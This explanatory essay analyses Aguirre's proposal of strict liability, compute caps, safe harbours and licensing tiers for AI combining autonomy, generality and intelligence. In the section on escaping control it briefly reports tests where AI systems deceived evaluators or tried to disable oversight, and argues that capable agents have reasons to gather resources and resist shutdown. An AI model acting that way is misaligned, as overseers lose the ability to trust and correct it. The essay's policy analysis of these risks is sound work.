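# Strict liability for AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence

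## The proposal and the legal ideas behind it

In his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed strict liability for AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Anyone who builds or runs such a system would have to pay for all the harm it does, whether or not they were careless. A developer whose system lacks one of the three traits could instead be held to the ordinary rule and pay only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care.

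Aguirre is a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who has researched cosmology, gravitation and statistical mechanics. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He was its executive director when the institute's podcast episode *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025) presented the essay, and its chief executive by the time of Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026). The essay gives his own views, which he calls compatible with the institute's official position but not a statement of it. Liability appears again in the show notes to the institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, an episode about his later essay series, *A Better Path for AI*.

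The 2025 essay is a heavily rewritten version of Aguirre's *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023). Its thesis is that governments should keep companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), at least until someone can show that it would stay under control. Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence at levels that match or exceed the best humans. He worries even more about superintelligence, meaning systems far beyond that level.

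The argument in Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary* starts from the fact that developers train modern AI to reach a goal and let it find its own means, rather than writing out instructions for it to follow. They therefore cannot reliably predict what it will do or read its reasons off the enormous set of numbers inside it. Aguirre thinks that companies are racing to make such systems autonomous because a machine that replaces workers could capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output. The dangers he lists include mass unemployment, power in the hands of a few firms, new weapons, war between states that fear a rival's lead, and loss of human control. Several of these would remain even if engineers learned to make AI do exactly what its owners want, since an obedient AGI could still put its owner in a position that other governments would not tolerate. Instead of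 AGI, he recommends what he calls Tool AI, which may be very capable but stays under human control and does not combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

### Four measures

The essay's eighth chapter contains a four-part plan for getting there: accounting for computation, caps on computation, enhanced liability, and safety standards that rise with risk.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP per second measures how fast a system runs. Aguirre cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

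Under the accounting rule, developers would report the compute of every model above 10²⁵ FLOP in training or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in operation. At first, good-faith quarterly estimates would be enough. Later, each model output would carry a cryptographically certified compute figure. Aguirre also counts a larger model's training compute toward the total for a smaller model trained on its text, so developers could not use distillation to get under a threshold. Trial runs that humans reviewed and discarded would not count.

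The caps turn these figures into legal limits, initially 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The first limit is about fifty times the GPT-4 estimate, and in March 2025 it exceeded the training compute of any existing system. The plan bans any model above either limit, however careful or rich its developer, until countries agree to lift the cap. Liability covers models within both limits, so it supplements the ban rather than fully replacing it.

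The safety standards would work through licences, with requirements ranging from simple notification to a full safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, open to outside review, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The owner of a passenger lift could build one from the breaking strength of the cables, the test records of the emergency brake and an independent inspector's report. Aguirre wants similar evidence for AI systems that act on their own, with an estimated probability of failure and reasons to trust that estimate.

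Aguirre expects liability to work sooner than the other measures. Regulators need time to write detailed standards, and the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. But developers are already liable to some degree for the damage they cause, so a legislature could increase that liability for the most dangerous systems without first settling the technical details. The prospect of paying damages would give companies a reason to avoid the riskiest projects and develop their own methods of assessing risk. Once regulation is in place, developers could return to ordinary liability by complying with it, and Aguirre expects regulation to replace liability as the main safeguard in the long run.

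The claim of speed is somewhat overstated, because strict liability for AI would itself require a statute, at least as Aguirre frames it. He complains that companies that say they favour reasonable regulation nearly always oppose particular bills. His example is SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill of 2024, which he regards as rather mild and which most AI companies opposed in public or in private. A bill that exposed the same companies to unlimited damages is unlikely to be more welcome. Liability would save the time an agency spends writing rules after a law passes, but not the time it takes to pass the law.

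The proposal is also unclear about AGI below the caps. Aguirre introduces the four measures as a way to implement a "prohibition on full AGI and superintelligence", but his table of risk tiers would allow a system strong in all three traits if national authorities approved its safety plan before training and its safety case before release. The prohibition comes from the numerical caps, which he aims mainly at superintelligence. A developer could still lawfully build AGI below the caps, at first at its own financial risk and later under licence. Aguirre hopes that companies would decline to build it until they could make it trustworthy, because their leaders would be exposed to liability.

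### How liability entered the plan

The liability regime was added late. In the November 2023 text, Aguirre set out a four-step plan, all of it about computation. First, the US government would ask companies to halt training runs above a limit. Second, it would require registration of large runs and build permission controls into AI chips. Third, an international agreement would extend the system abroad. Fourth, an international agency would enforce the limits. A revision that mentions Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, keeps the same four steps. The 2023 text mentions liability for a narrower purpose, to hold developers responsible for systems that impersonate people.

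The plan in the 2024 version of the essay did not include strict liability for AGI or a way to drop to a lower level of liability by leaving out one of the traits. The March 2025 rewrite added both.

The 2025 version also raised the compute limits. The 2024 revision set them at 10²⁵ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for operation, which would have frozen AI at about the level of GPT-4. The 2025 limits are a hundred times higher for training and ten thousand times higher for speed, although the newer counting method includes more, which narrows the difference somewhat. A special liability rule would have had little use under the old limits, because the systems it targets could scarcely have existed, but the new limits permit a wide range of powerful systems. Aguirre acknowledges this, calling a compute limit "a somewhat blunt tool" because compute is a proxy for capability, which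 is itself a proxy for risk. He concedes that a cap will probably fail to keep out an AGI capable of serious disruption unless it is very low.

That band will also widen with time. A study that Aguirre cites found that the compute needed for a given level of performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same rate held for the most capable systems, the requirement would fall by a factor of nearly a hundred in five years, and a model that needs 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP today would fall under a cap of 10²⁷. Aguirre answers that an international agency could lower the cap. The liability rule would need no such adjustment because it is based on what a system can do.

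### The legal terms

Tort law lets people sue those who have wrongfully harmed them, even if the two sides never had a contract. A cyclist knocked down by a car, for example, can bring a tort claim against the driver. If the claim succeeds, the court orders the driver to pay damages, which is money for losses such as the hospital bill, lost wages and a new bicycle.

Damages compensate the victim and give other people a reason to take care. The law professor Gabriel Weil, the guest in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), used car accidents to explain why he wants AI companies to face the same pressure. A driver who expects to pay for any injury will not text at the wheel and may skip an unnecessary trip. Weil added that liability works best for concentrated harm. Exhaust fumes hurt many people slightly, and few of them would find it worth suing, so a tax works better.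 Among the dangers Aguirre lists, an AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital resembles a car accident. Mass unemployment or a gradual shift of power to a few companies looks much more like exhaust fumes, and strict liability would do little to prevent either.

Tort claims are usually based on negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. A driver who hits someone while texting is negligent. But if a child runs out from between two parked cars and is hit by a driver who was going slowly and watching the road, the driver has done nothing wrong. The court awards nothing, and the child's family bears the cost. This rule, also called fault-based liability, always leaves some losses with the victims.

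Strict liability moves those losses to whoever caused them. The standard example is a wild animal. If a tiger escapes and mauls a neighbour, its keeper has to pay, even if the cage was the best available. The neighbour still has to prove that the tiger caused the wounds, but not that the lock was faulty. Aguirre mentions wild animals with some amusement, and his more serious precedent is the transport of hazardous materials, where regulation and court decisions have made carriers strictly liable for cargoes such as explosives, petrol, poisons and radioactive waste.

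Product liability covers harm from defective goods, and it mixes strict liability with negligence. If one toaster leaves the factory with a bare wire and shocks its buyer, the manufacturer pays, no matter how good its quality control was. If every toaster of that model overheats because of its design, US law is now less generous to the buyer. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives the history. For several decades manufacturers could be strictly liable for both kinds of defect. In 1998 the American Law Institute, which writes guidance for judges, published its Third Restatement on product liability. It moved design defects to a test that weighs a design's risks against its usefulness, which in practice comes close to asking whether the manufacturer was negligent.

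The distinction between manufacturing and design defects is hard to apply to AI models. Every copy of a model is identical, so a dangerous tendency in one copy is present in all of them, which looks more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect. An injured person who relied on product law alone would probably have to argue about whether the developer's choices were reasonable, which Aguirre wants to avoid. He points out that AI systems are complex, that nobody fully understands how they operate, and that many parties may have contributed to a dangerous one, so fault would be hard to trace and even harder to assign.

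Joint and several liability applies when more than one party is responsible for the same harm. Suppose a plumber and an electrician both do shoddy work in the same kitchen, and a leak reaches a badly fitted socket and starts a fire that burns the house down. The owner can collect the entire loss from either of them, and the one who pays must then recover the other's share. Similarly, one company may train an AI model and another may build it into a service. Aguirre would let the victim claim everything from either company and leave the two to divide the loss between themselves. The victim would then not have to work out each company's share of the blame, which an outsider could hardly do. However, a small firm could have to pay the full amount if its larger partner went bankrupt, and the companies would presumably account for that risk in their contracts.

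An injunction is a court order to do something or, more often, to stop doing something. A court can grant one before any harm occurs, while damages come afterwards. For example, a homeowner whose neighbour is digging a pit that threatens to undermine the wall between them can ask a court to stop the digging before the wall falls. Aguirre wants the liability statute to let judges halt the training or running of an AI system that is clearly dangerous to the public, in case the prospect of damages has not deterred the developer.

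A safe harbour protects those who meet its conditions from a heavier form of liability. Under US copyright law, for example, a video site that promptly takes down a pirated film when the owner complains generally does not have to pay damages for its user's upload. In Aguirre's plan, a developer qualifies by showing that a system is small, weak, narrow or passive, or that it is safe and controllable. The developer then faces ordinary fault-based liability, which is lighter but still far from immunity. The burden of proof is on the developer, so an advanced system is treated as dangerous until its developer shows that it is not.

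## How the liability tiers and safe harbours would work

Aguirre sets out the terms of the liability regime in Appendix C of *Keep the Future Human*, a short list of provisions for someone drafting a bill. The drafter would still have to work out many of the details.

### The default rule

The first provision classifies creating or operating a highly general, capable and autonomous AI system as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a category US courts already use for work such as blasting with explosives. Normally a judge decides whether an activity belongs in that category. If a statute settled the question, victims would not have to persuade a court that running such a system is abnormally dangerous.

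The declaration results in strict, joint and several liability for "any harms done by the model or its outputs/actions". "Any" includes small harms as well as disasters, and Aguirre makes no exception for harm that a user asked for. If a thief persuades the agent to rob a bank, the developer is liable for the bank's loss. Aguirre does not say whether the developer could then recover the money from the thief.

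The rule applies to those who create, provide or host a model. A footnote in Keep the Future Human exempts end users. The exemption is easy to apply to someone who types a request into a website, but harder to apply to a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers for its own staff, because the company is both a user and a host. Since Appendix C attaches liability to "operating" a system, the company would probably be strictly liable to any outsiders it harmed.

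Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Gross negligence is an extreme lack of care. An example would probably be a chief executive releasing an agent the day after the safety team reports that its off switch does not work. Wilful misconduct means knowing wrongdoing, such as sending the regulator false compute figures. Aguirre wants this clause because lawsuits against companies take years and tend to end in payments that are very small for the companies.

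The company pays whether or not anyone was careless, while its leaders pay only if they behaved badly. Aguirre blurs this difference when he writes that the companies' "own leadership are the parties at risk". An executive who took every sensible precaution would owe nothing personally, even if a disaster followed.

Under the last part of the default rule, the statute would list the situations that justify an injunction, but Aguirre does not say what belongs on the list or who may apply. Who may apply matters because almost nobody outside an AI company knows what is running in its data centre, whereas a homeowner can see the neighbour's pit getting deeper. A regulator that receives compute reports would know more, so a government lawyer seems the most practical applicant. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, lets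 the state's attorney general seek injunctions.

### Five ways back to ordinary liability

A developer can return to ordinary liability by showing that any one of these descriptions fits the system:

- Low compute: the developer trains and runs the model below a limit at least ten times lower than the caps.
- Weak: the system performs, roughly, below human expert level at the tasks for which it is intended.
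- Narrow: the system has a fixed and quite limited range of tasks, and the developer designed and trained it specifically for them.
- Passive: the system has very little ability to act, or to carry out complex many-step tasks, without direct human involvement and control. This must remain true even after modest modification.
- Guaranteed controllable: the developer can prove that the system is safe, secure and controllable, or a risk analysis puts the expected harm at a negligible level.

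The clause about modification makes the passive harbour harder to claim. A chatbot that only answers questions would not count as passive if a hobbyist could spend a weekend connecting it to a web browser and a bank account, and it then worked competently on its own. For models whose weights anyone can download, Aguirre would have regulators assume that people will remove any safeguard they can.

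The weak harbour has no such clause, and it contains a loophole. Appendix C measures weakness by the tasks a system is intended for, whereas Appendix D, which defines the three traits for licensing, measures intelligence by the tasks the system does best. A developer could take a model that is expert at breaking into computer networks, market it as a general office helper, show that it writes mediocre reports, and claim the weak harbour. A bill should use Appendix D's wording in both places.

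To claim most of the harbours, a developer must prepare a safety case and have it approved by a government agency or an auditor credentialed by one. The compute harbour requires only credible estimates of the model's total training compute and its maximum speed in operation. A start-up with a small model could submit those two numbers, while a large laboratory claiming that its best model is passive would have to document the claim and defend it to the agency or auditor.

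The developer bears the burden of proof, so missing evidence no longer hurts the victim. In a negligence case, the victim would need documents that are mostly on the developer's computers. If nobody can tell whether a model is able to act on its own, the developer's claim that it is passive fails, and the developer remains strictly liable. Aguirre expects companies to test more and keep better records as a result.

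It is less clear which developers need to apply for a safe harbour. Strict liability covers only systems with all three traits, so a narrow system would seem to be exempt without an application. The victim may have to prove all three traits in court, in which case a safe harbour only gives the developer certainty in advance. Or the law may presume that every powerful model has the traits until its developer shows otherwise. Aguirre's explanation supports the second interpretation, since he wants developers to "show that powerful models are safe enough". But he also expects some cases to reach court without anyone having claimed a safe harbour, and he leaves how judges should handle them to future standards. A sensible rule would let a developer who never applied show the same thing at trial.

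### The ceiling on the compute harbour

Appendix C does not give a figure for the low-compute limit, but the caps imply a maximum. A limit at least ten times lower than the caps can be no higher than:

- 10²⁷ ÷ 10 = 10²⁶ FLOP for training
- 10²⁰ ÷ 10 = 10¹⁹ FLOP per second for operation

A model has to be below both the training and operating limits, because Aguirre refers to models "trained and operated" under the threshold. The training limit is five times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4. Aguirre roughly equates 10¹⁸ FLOP per second with 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the operating limit corresponds to about 10,000 chips.

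With the limit at this ceiling, the harbour would be very wide. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN noted that the figure includes the later stages of training, and a reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still exceed 10²⁶ FLOP (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is five times the ceiling and half the cap.

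Some of the most capable models in the world might qualify for fault-based liability because of two compute figures alone, without anyone examining what they can do. This undercuts the main advantage of basing liability on traits, which is that it avoids using compute as a proxy for danger. McCandlish said much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, so the problem is likely to grow.

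Aguirre's count reduces the problem a little because it includes the compute used to prepare data and to train any larger model that a system learned from. A Claude model that is under 10²⁶ FLOP by Anthropic's count could be over it by his.

A lower limit would be a more dependable remedy, and Appendix C allows one. Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulation of large developers' models start at 10²⁵ FLOP. The same figure would suit the compute safe harbour, because Aguirre's plan requires developers to start reporting at that level. Every model that developers must report would then need a safety case to escape strict liability.

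### The licensing tiers

Appendix D sorts systems into five risk tiers, from RT-0 to RT-4, and states what a developer must do before training and before release.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one trait | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
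| RT-2 | Strong in two traits | Registration with the national authority | Approved safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three traits | National authority's approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, plus cybersecurity, controllability, a permanent off switch, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use |
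| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap |

The RT-2 audits include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, both with and without access to its internal workings. Authorities must approve the model wherever people can use it, so a company selling to thirty countries might need thirty approvals.

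Liability determines who pays after a system causes harm. Its tiers mostly match those of the licensing scheme, which sets out what developers must do in advance. Strict liability is the default for RT-3 systems, which combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers of RT-0, RT-1 and RT-2 systems can claim fault-based liability because those systems lack at least one of these traits. Nobody may lawfully build an RT-4 system.

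The liability and licensing tiers do not always match. Low training compute can excuse a developer from strict liability, but it does not lower the licensing tier. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and strong in all three traits would need an RT-3 licence, yet under the highest possible compute limit its developer would be liable only for negligence. The tiers can also differ for specialised systems that are unusually dangerous. Aguirre suggests that an expert virology system should probably be in a higher licensing tier even if it is narrow and passive. He proposes no matching exception for liability, so its developer could claim two safe harbours, and people harmed by a virus it helped to design would have to prove negligence.

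The standards of proof differ as well. RT-3 requires a risk of *major* harm below an authorised level, while the fifth safe harbour requires either a proof of safety or *negligible* expected harm. Suppose an authority tolerates a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that an agent causes $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, which few people would call negligible, so the developer could hold a licence and still be strictly liable.

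That would change once compliance with regulation became a safe harbour. Aguirre also writes in Keep the Future Human that the harbours for weak, narrow and passive systems can turn into lighter regulatory regimes. Little would change for the maker of a passive chatbot, which could reuse the safety case it wrote to escape strict liability, with some additions, to get an RT-2 licence. The maker of an RT-3 system would gain much more, because once licensed and compliant it would owe damages only if it had been careless. Strict liability would then apply mainly to companies that broke the rules or operated without a licence.

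Aguirre accepts this because he thinks that "liability is not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risks to the public. But liability also compensates victims. If a licensed agent caused a disaster even though its developer had followed every rule and taken every reasonable precaution, the victims would get nothing. They would lose their protection for the very systems Aguirre considers most dangerous. A legislature could avoid this by letting a licence protect developers from penalties and injunctions while leaving them strictly liable for damages.

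### Five systems classified

The following table applies the two schemes to five systems, assuming that the developers of the first four successfully claim a safe harbour.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Strong | Weak | Depends on how well it drives | RT-1 or RT-2 | Fault-based, because narrow |
| Protein-folding model | Weak | Weak | Strong | RT-1 | Fault-based, because narrow, passive and low in compute |
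| Passive expert chatbot | Weak | Strong | Strong | RT-2 | Fault-based, because passive |
| Modest personal assistant | Strong | Strong | Weak | RT-2 | Fault-based, because weak |
| Autonomous expert agent | Strong | Strong | Strong | RT-3 | Strict |

Aguirre uses a self-driving car as one example of strong autonomy without generality. If the car drives as well as an expert human, it is also strong in intelligence and moves up to RT-2. Its liability does not change, because it can still only drive. Existing vehicle regulation would continue to apply.

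The protein-folding model is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Aguirre says it used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The compute safe harbour's ceiling is half a million times higher, so AlphaFold's developer would not need to argue about the system's autonomy, generality or intelligence.

The chatbot and the assistant are each only one trait away from strict liability. The chatbot's developer has to show that customers could not easily turn it into an agent. The assistant can already book and pay for a trip, but it stays in the lower category because it does nothing as well as an expert. If its developer replaces the underlying model with a better one, the assistant could become an autonomous expert agent within days, with no visible change to the product.

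The agent's developer could prove that the system is controllable, or claim the compute harbour if the model is small enough. It could also remove a trait, for example by making a person approve every important step. But the approval step would have to be difficult to disable, or the system would fail the test of modest modification.

### Dividing a loss of $900 million

Suppose a large AI company trains a base model, a second company fine-tunes it (trains it further) to manage refrigerated warehouses, and a third company hosts it and sells access. The resulting agent has high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and no safe harbour applies to it. Over a holiday weekend, it switches off the cooling in hundreds of warehouses to save electricity, and pharmacies and food wholesalers lose $900 million of stock. The host goes bankrupt with no assets left.

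The stock owners need to prove that the agent caused their loss. The strict liability rule does not cover the warehouse operators because they were end users. If a court assigned 50% of the responsibility to the base developer, 30% to the fine-tuner and 20% to the host, their shares would be $450 million, $270 million and $180 million. The host's $180 million would be unavailable, and the liability rule would determine who bears that shortfall.

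| Rule | Base developer pays | Fine-tuner pays | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company owes only its own share | $450 million | $270 million | $180 million |
| Joint and several; the base developer absorbs the host's share | $630 million | $270 million | Nothing |
| Joint and several; the solvent companies split the host's share | $562.5 million | $337.5 million | Nothing |

Under joint and several liability, the stock owners can demand the full $900 million from the base developer. The base developer then collects $270 million from the fine-tuner and nothing from the host, so it pays $630 million itself. Alternatively, the law could divide the host's unpaid $180 million between the other two companies in proportion to their original shares of 50% and 30%. The base developer would take on another $112.5 million and the fine-tuner another $67.5 million.

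Aguirre does not choose between these methods, so a statute would have to. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would divide losses among developers according to how much each contributed to the harm, and would exempt independent hosts.

The arrangement could be disrupted if only one of the companies has a safe harbour. Suppose the base model took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the fine-tuner added 2 × 10²⁵. Under Aguirre's accounting rules, a fine-tuned model's compute includes that of its base model, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, the base model qualifies for the compute-based safe harbour but the finished agent does not.

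If the base developer keeps its safe harbour after someone else has modified the model, the victims have a strict liability claim only against the fine-tuner and the bankrupt host. A fine-tuner worth $400 million would leave $500 million of the loss unpaid. To collect the rest, the victims would have to prove that the base developer was careless, a burden Aguirre wanted to spare them. Large companies would also have a reason to stop just below the limit and let smaller partners finish the training. A drafter could prevent this by tying liability to the system that caused the harm, so that the same rule applies to everyone who helped build it.

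### Auditors and mistaken approvals

The regime depends heavily on whoever approves the safety cases, and Aguirre says little about the approvers. An agency would accredit auditors, but he does not say which agency, who would pay the auditors or how they could lose their accreditation. An auditor who relies on AI companies for work has a reason to be lenient. Under Appendix C, industry consortia would develop the definitions and standards with non-profits and government agencies, so the companies would also help write the rules. The appendix does not specify who would decide if these groups disagreed about what counts as passive.

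Some US states have started to address accreditation. California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating independent organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). CIO Dive reported that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described an Illinois statute as the only US AI law that required third-party audits. Independent assessors of this kind could one day judge safe harbour claims, but they would first need agreed tests for autonomy, generality and intelligence.

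Even a competent auditor will sometimes certify a system wrongly, and Appendix C does not say whether the certificate still protects the developer when that happens. For example, an auditor might certify a chatbot as passive, and a few months later someone might write a short program that turns it into an agent and empties a payroll company's accounts. If the certificate still protects the developer, the payroll company has to prove negligence, and the developer will cite the certificate as evidence of its care. If the certificate becomes void once it is found to be mistaken, developers get little certainty from it and have less reason to apply. Appendix C also does not say whether a developer must apply again after updating a model or giving it new tools.

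An early draft of SB 813 dealt with part of this problem. Courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care only if its certificate was in force when the injury happened, and the victim could have presented evidence to the contrary. This was a smaller reward than Aguirre's safe harbour, which replaces strict liability with negligence, because the presumption applied within a negligence case. It no longer appears in the legislature's summary of the final law.

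In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warned California against safe harbours that limit existing tort liability, calling them "a risky bet" under uncertainty. Aguirre's version is less risky in one respect, because a developer that receives a safe harbour by mistake still faces ordinary negligence law, so victims are no worse off than they would be without his statute. But they lose the extra protection it was meant to give them, so a certificate should at least lapse if the developer withheld evidence or changed the system in a way that affects the trait it covers.

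## Autonomy, generality and intelligence, and why their combination matters

An auditor who judges a safe harbour claim has to know what each trait means. Aguirre defines all three in Appendix D of Keep the Future Human, with examples from early 2025.

| Trait | A system is strong in it if | Examples | Non-examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It can carry out many-step tasks or complex actions that matter in the real world without significant human oversight, or someone could easily make it do so | Autonomous vehicles, robots, financial trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
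| Generality | It has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, autonomous vehicles, image generators |
| Intelligence | It matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari video games without being given their rules. OpenAI's o3 model works through a problem step by step before it answers.

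### Autonomy

Autonomy depends on how much a system does without supervision. A trading bot that buys and sells all day without anyone approving its orders is highly autonomous, even if it follows one simple rule. Agency is the ability to take actions in pursuit of a goal, and a system can have it with little autonomy. For example, a travel assistant might plan a trip but ask its user to confirm every booking. If its developer removes the confirmations, the assistant becomes more autonomous but not more intelligent.

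Aguirre notes that a system could have autonomy, generality and intelligence without being sentient, meaning able to have experiences. He put the chance that existing techniques would produce human-level agency at 95%, and sentience at 15%. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, the philosophers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) also define AI agents without requiring human-like minds, since a robot can navigate a room without holding beliefs about it as a person would. A court could therefore decide whether a system is autonomous without settling whether it is conscious.

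A standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig uses "autonomy" differently. In the passage that *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of what it has perceived and learned for itself. A trading bot with hand-written rules would have almost no autonomy in this sense. A statute should rule out this meaning, or a company could argue that its agent is not autonomous because engineers wrote its instructions.

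Aguirre's definition of autonomy also combines several properties that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate separately, each on a scale from 0 to 5. They use "autonomy" only for freedom from outside direction. "Efficacy" is how much a system can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter to people, and "goal complexity" is how hard a goal the system can break down and pursue. The combined definition makes for a shorter statute, but a developer could reduce one property and claim to have reduced autonomy as a whole.

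### Generality

A system can have many uses and still be narrow. People use image generators for adverts, wedding invitations and textbook diagrams, but Aguirre counts them as narrow because they do the same kind of task each time. Training a system for a single goal doesn't necessarily make it narrow. Some people call language models narrow because developers first train them only to predict text, but Aguirre disagrees, since predicting text well requires many different abilities.

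MuZero is a strange example of strong generality. Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre describes narrow AI as AI that needs retraining for new tasks, and DeepMind trained MuZero separately for each game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a scale on which a system that masters related tasks, such as board games, scores 2 for generality. They give ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 and Waymo's self-driving car a 2, and Aguirre lists the car's class of system as not general. Aguirre may have meant MuZero's learning method, which works for many games, rather than the trained program, which plays one. A statute should classify the trained program, because that is what could cause harm.

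The scores also show that generality comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised an earlier scheme for sorting systems into just two groups, narrow and general. Aguirre agrees that his categories are points on a spectrum. He expects developers working under a compute cap to spend perhaps half their budget on general training and half on a few specialities. The resulting system would have near-human general ability and superhuman ability in its specialities, so its developer would struggle to claim it was narrow.

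### Intelligence

Intelligence here means competence, whether or not the system acts on it. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins at expert level but does not act on its predictions. A robotic lawn mower is more autonomous, since it can work all afternoon without supervision, but it has no expert-level skill.

In his chapter on alternatives to AGI, Aguirre describes intelligence less carefully, as the ability to "plan and execute activities" that serve a set of goals. By that standard, AlphaFold would hardly be intelligent, because it carries out no plans, and every highly intelligent system would already be somewhat autonomous. The definition in Appendix D avoids this overlap, so it is better for a law that treats the traits separately.

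### The argument for targeting the combination

Aguirre never sets out his case as a formal argument, but it relies on four premises:

1. A system with all three traits can replace people outright and escape their control.
2. If a system lacks any one of the traits, people still have a way to control it.
3. Most of the benefits of AI are available without the full combination.
4. Other people cannot easily put the missing trait back.

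If all four are true, a law that places the heaviest burden on the combination will push developers towards safer products at little cost to everyone else.

### Replacing people and escaping control

A manager can give a good employee a vague goal and come back a month later. Aguirre thinks a company could do the same only with software that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. He quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI, which includes all three traits: a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

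The argument about control starts with how well people can predict a system's behaviour. A chess program may play a move that nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess, whereas a general system can surprise its developers with the kind of thing it does. If the system is also autonomous, nobody checks the unexpected action before it takes effect, and if it is highly intelligent, its plan will probably work. Aguirre adds that a capable agent with almost any goal has reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. He points to tests in which AI systems deceived their evaluators or tried to disable oversight. But he describes those systems as relatively passive, so some of the behaviour he fears appeared before any system had the full combination.

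The claim about replacement is more plausible if it is narrowed to replacing workers in nearly every occupation at once. A self-driving car can put a taxi driver out of work without any generality, and Aguirre accepts that AI would probably displace a great deal of labour even if nobody built AGI. He relies on modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators, in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of jobs and then collapse once it has taken over too much.

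The three traits don't account for whether a system can affect the real world. Aguirre rates MuZero strong in generality and intelligence, and it can play a whole game without help. Only the requirement that actions matter in the real world keeps it out of the most dangerous category. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure this ability with a separate efficacy score. They give AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, the same autonomy score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a 3, but AlphaGo scores only 1 for efficacy, compared with Claude's 3, because it can affect nothing outside the game.

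This matters more for licensing than for liability. Because MuZero is strong in two of the three traits, it would need an approved safety case and independent audits before anyone could release it to play video games. Strict liability would cost its developer almost nothing, since there are no damages to pay when a program harms nobody.

### What control remains

People have a different kind of control over an AI system depending on whether it lacks autonomy, generality or intelligence. If it lacks autonomy, a person decides whether to act on its output. If it lacks generality, people know in advance what sort of thing it will do. If it lacks intelligence, experts can spot its mistakes and outmanoeuvre it if necessary.

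A system might design modifications to viruses at expert level, but do nothing else and only answer questions. Its user would be fully in control of it, and could still use it to try to start a pandemic. The second premise is about systems escaping human control, and it offers little protection against people who misuse them.

Aguirre recognises that tool AI can be dangerous. He compares it to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger, since a chainsaw is not safe but will not attack anyone by itself. He therefore proposes a higher licensing tier for expert virology systems. This has a partial precedent in how the 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, treated biological capabilities. The exception would have to be wider than virology, because the same reasoning applies to nerve agents and to software that breaks into power grids. A legislature could list such fields and exclude any system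 expert in them from the safe harbours for narrow and passive systems.

Keeping a system passive also gives its users less control the further its abilities exceed theirs. Aguirre calls it disingenuous to speak of "advice" from a system so far beyond its users that they cannot understand its reasons. He imagines a chief executive whose competitors all use AGI aides. The executive's own aide keeps giving good recommendations, and eventually the executive's job is just to approve each decision by clicking "yes, go ahead". An auditor should therefore check both whether the software waits for approval and whether the people approving an action have the time and knowledge to refuse it.

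### Tool AI and what it would cost

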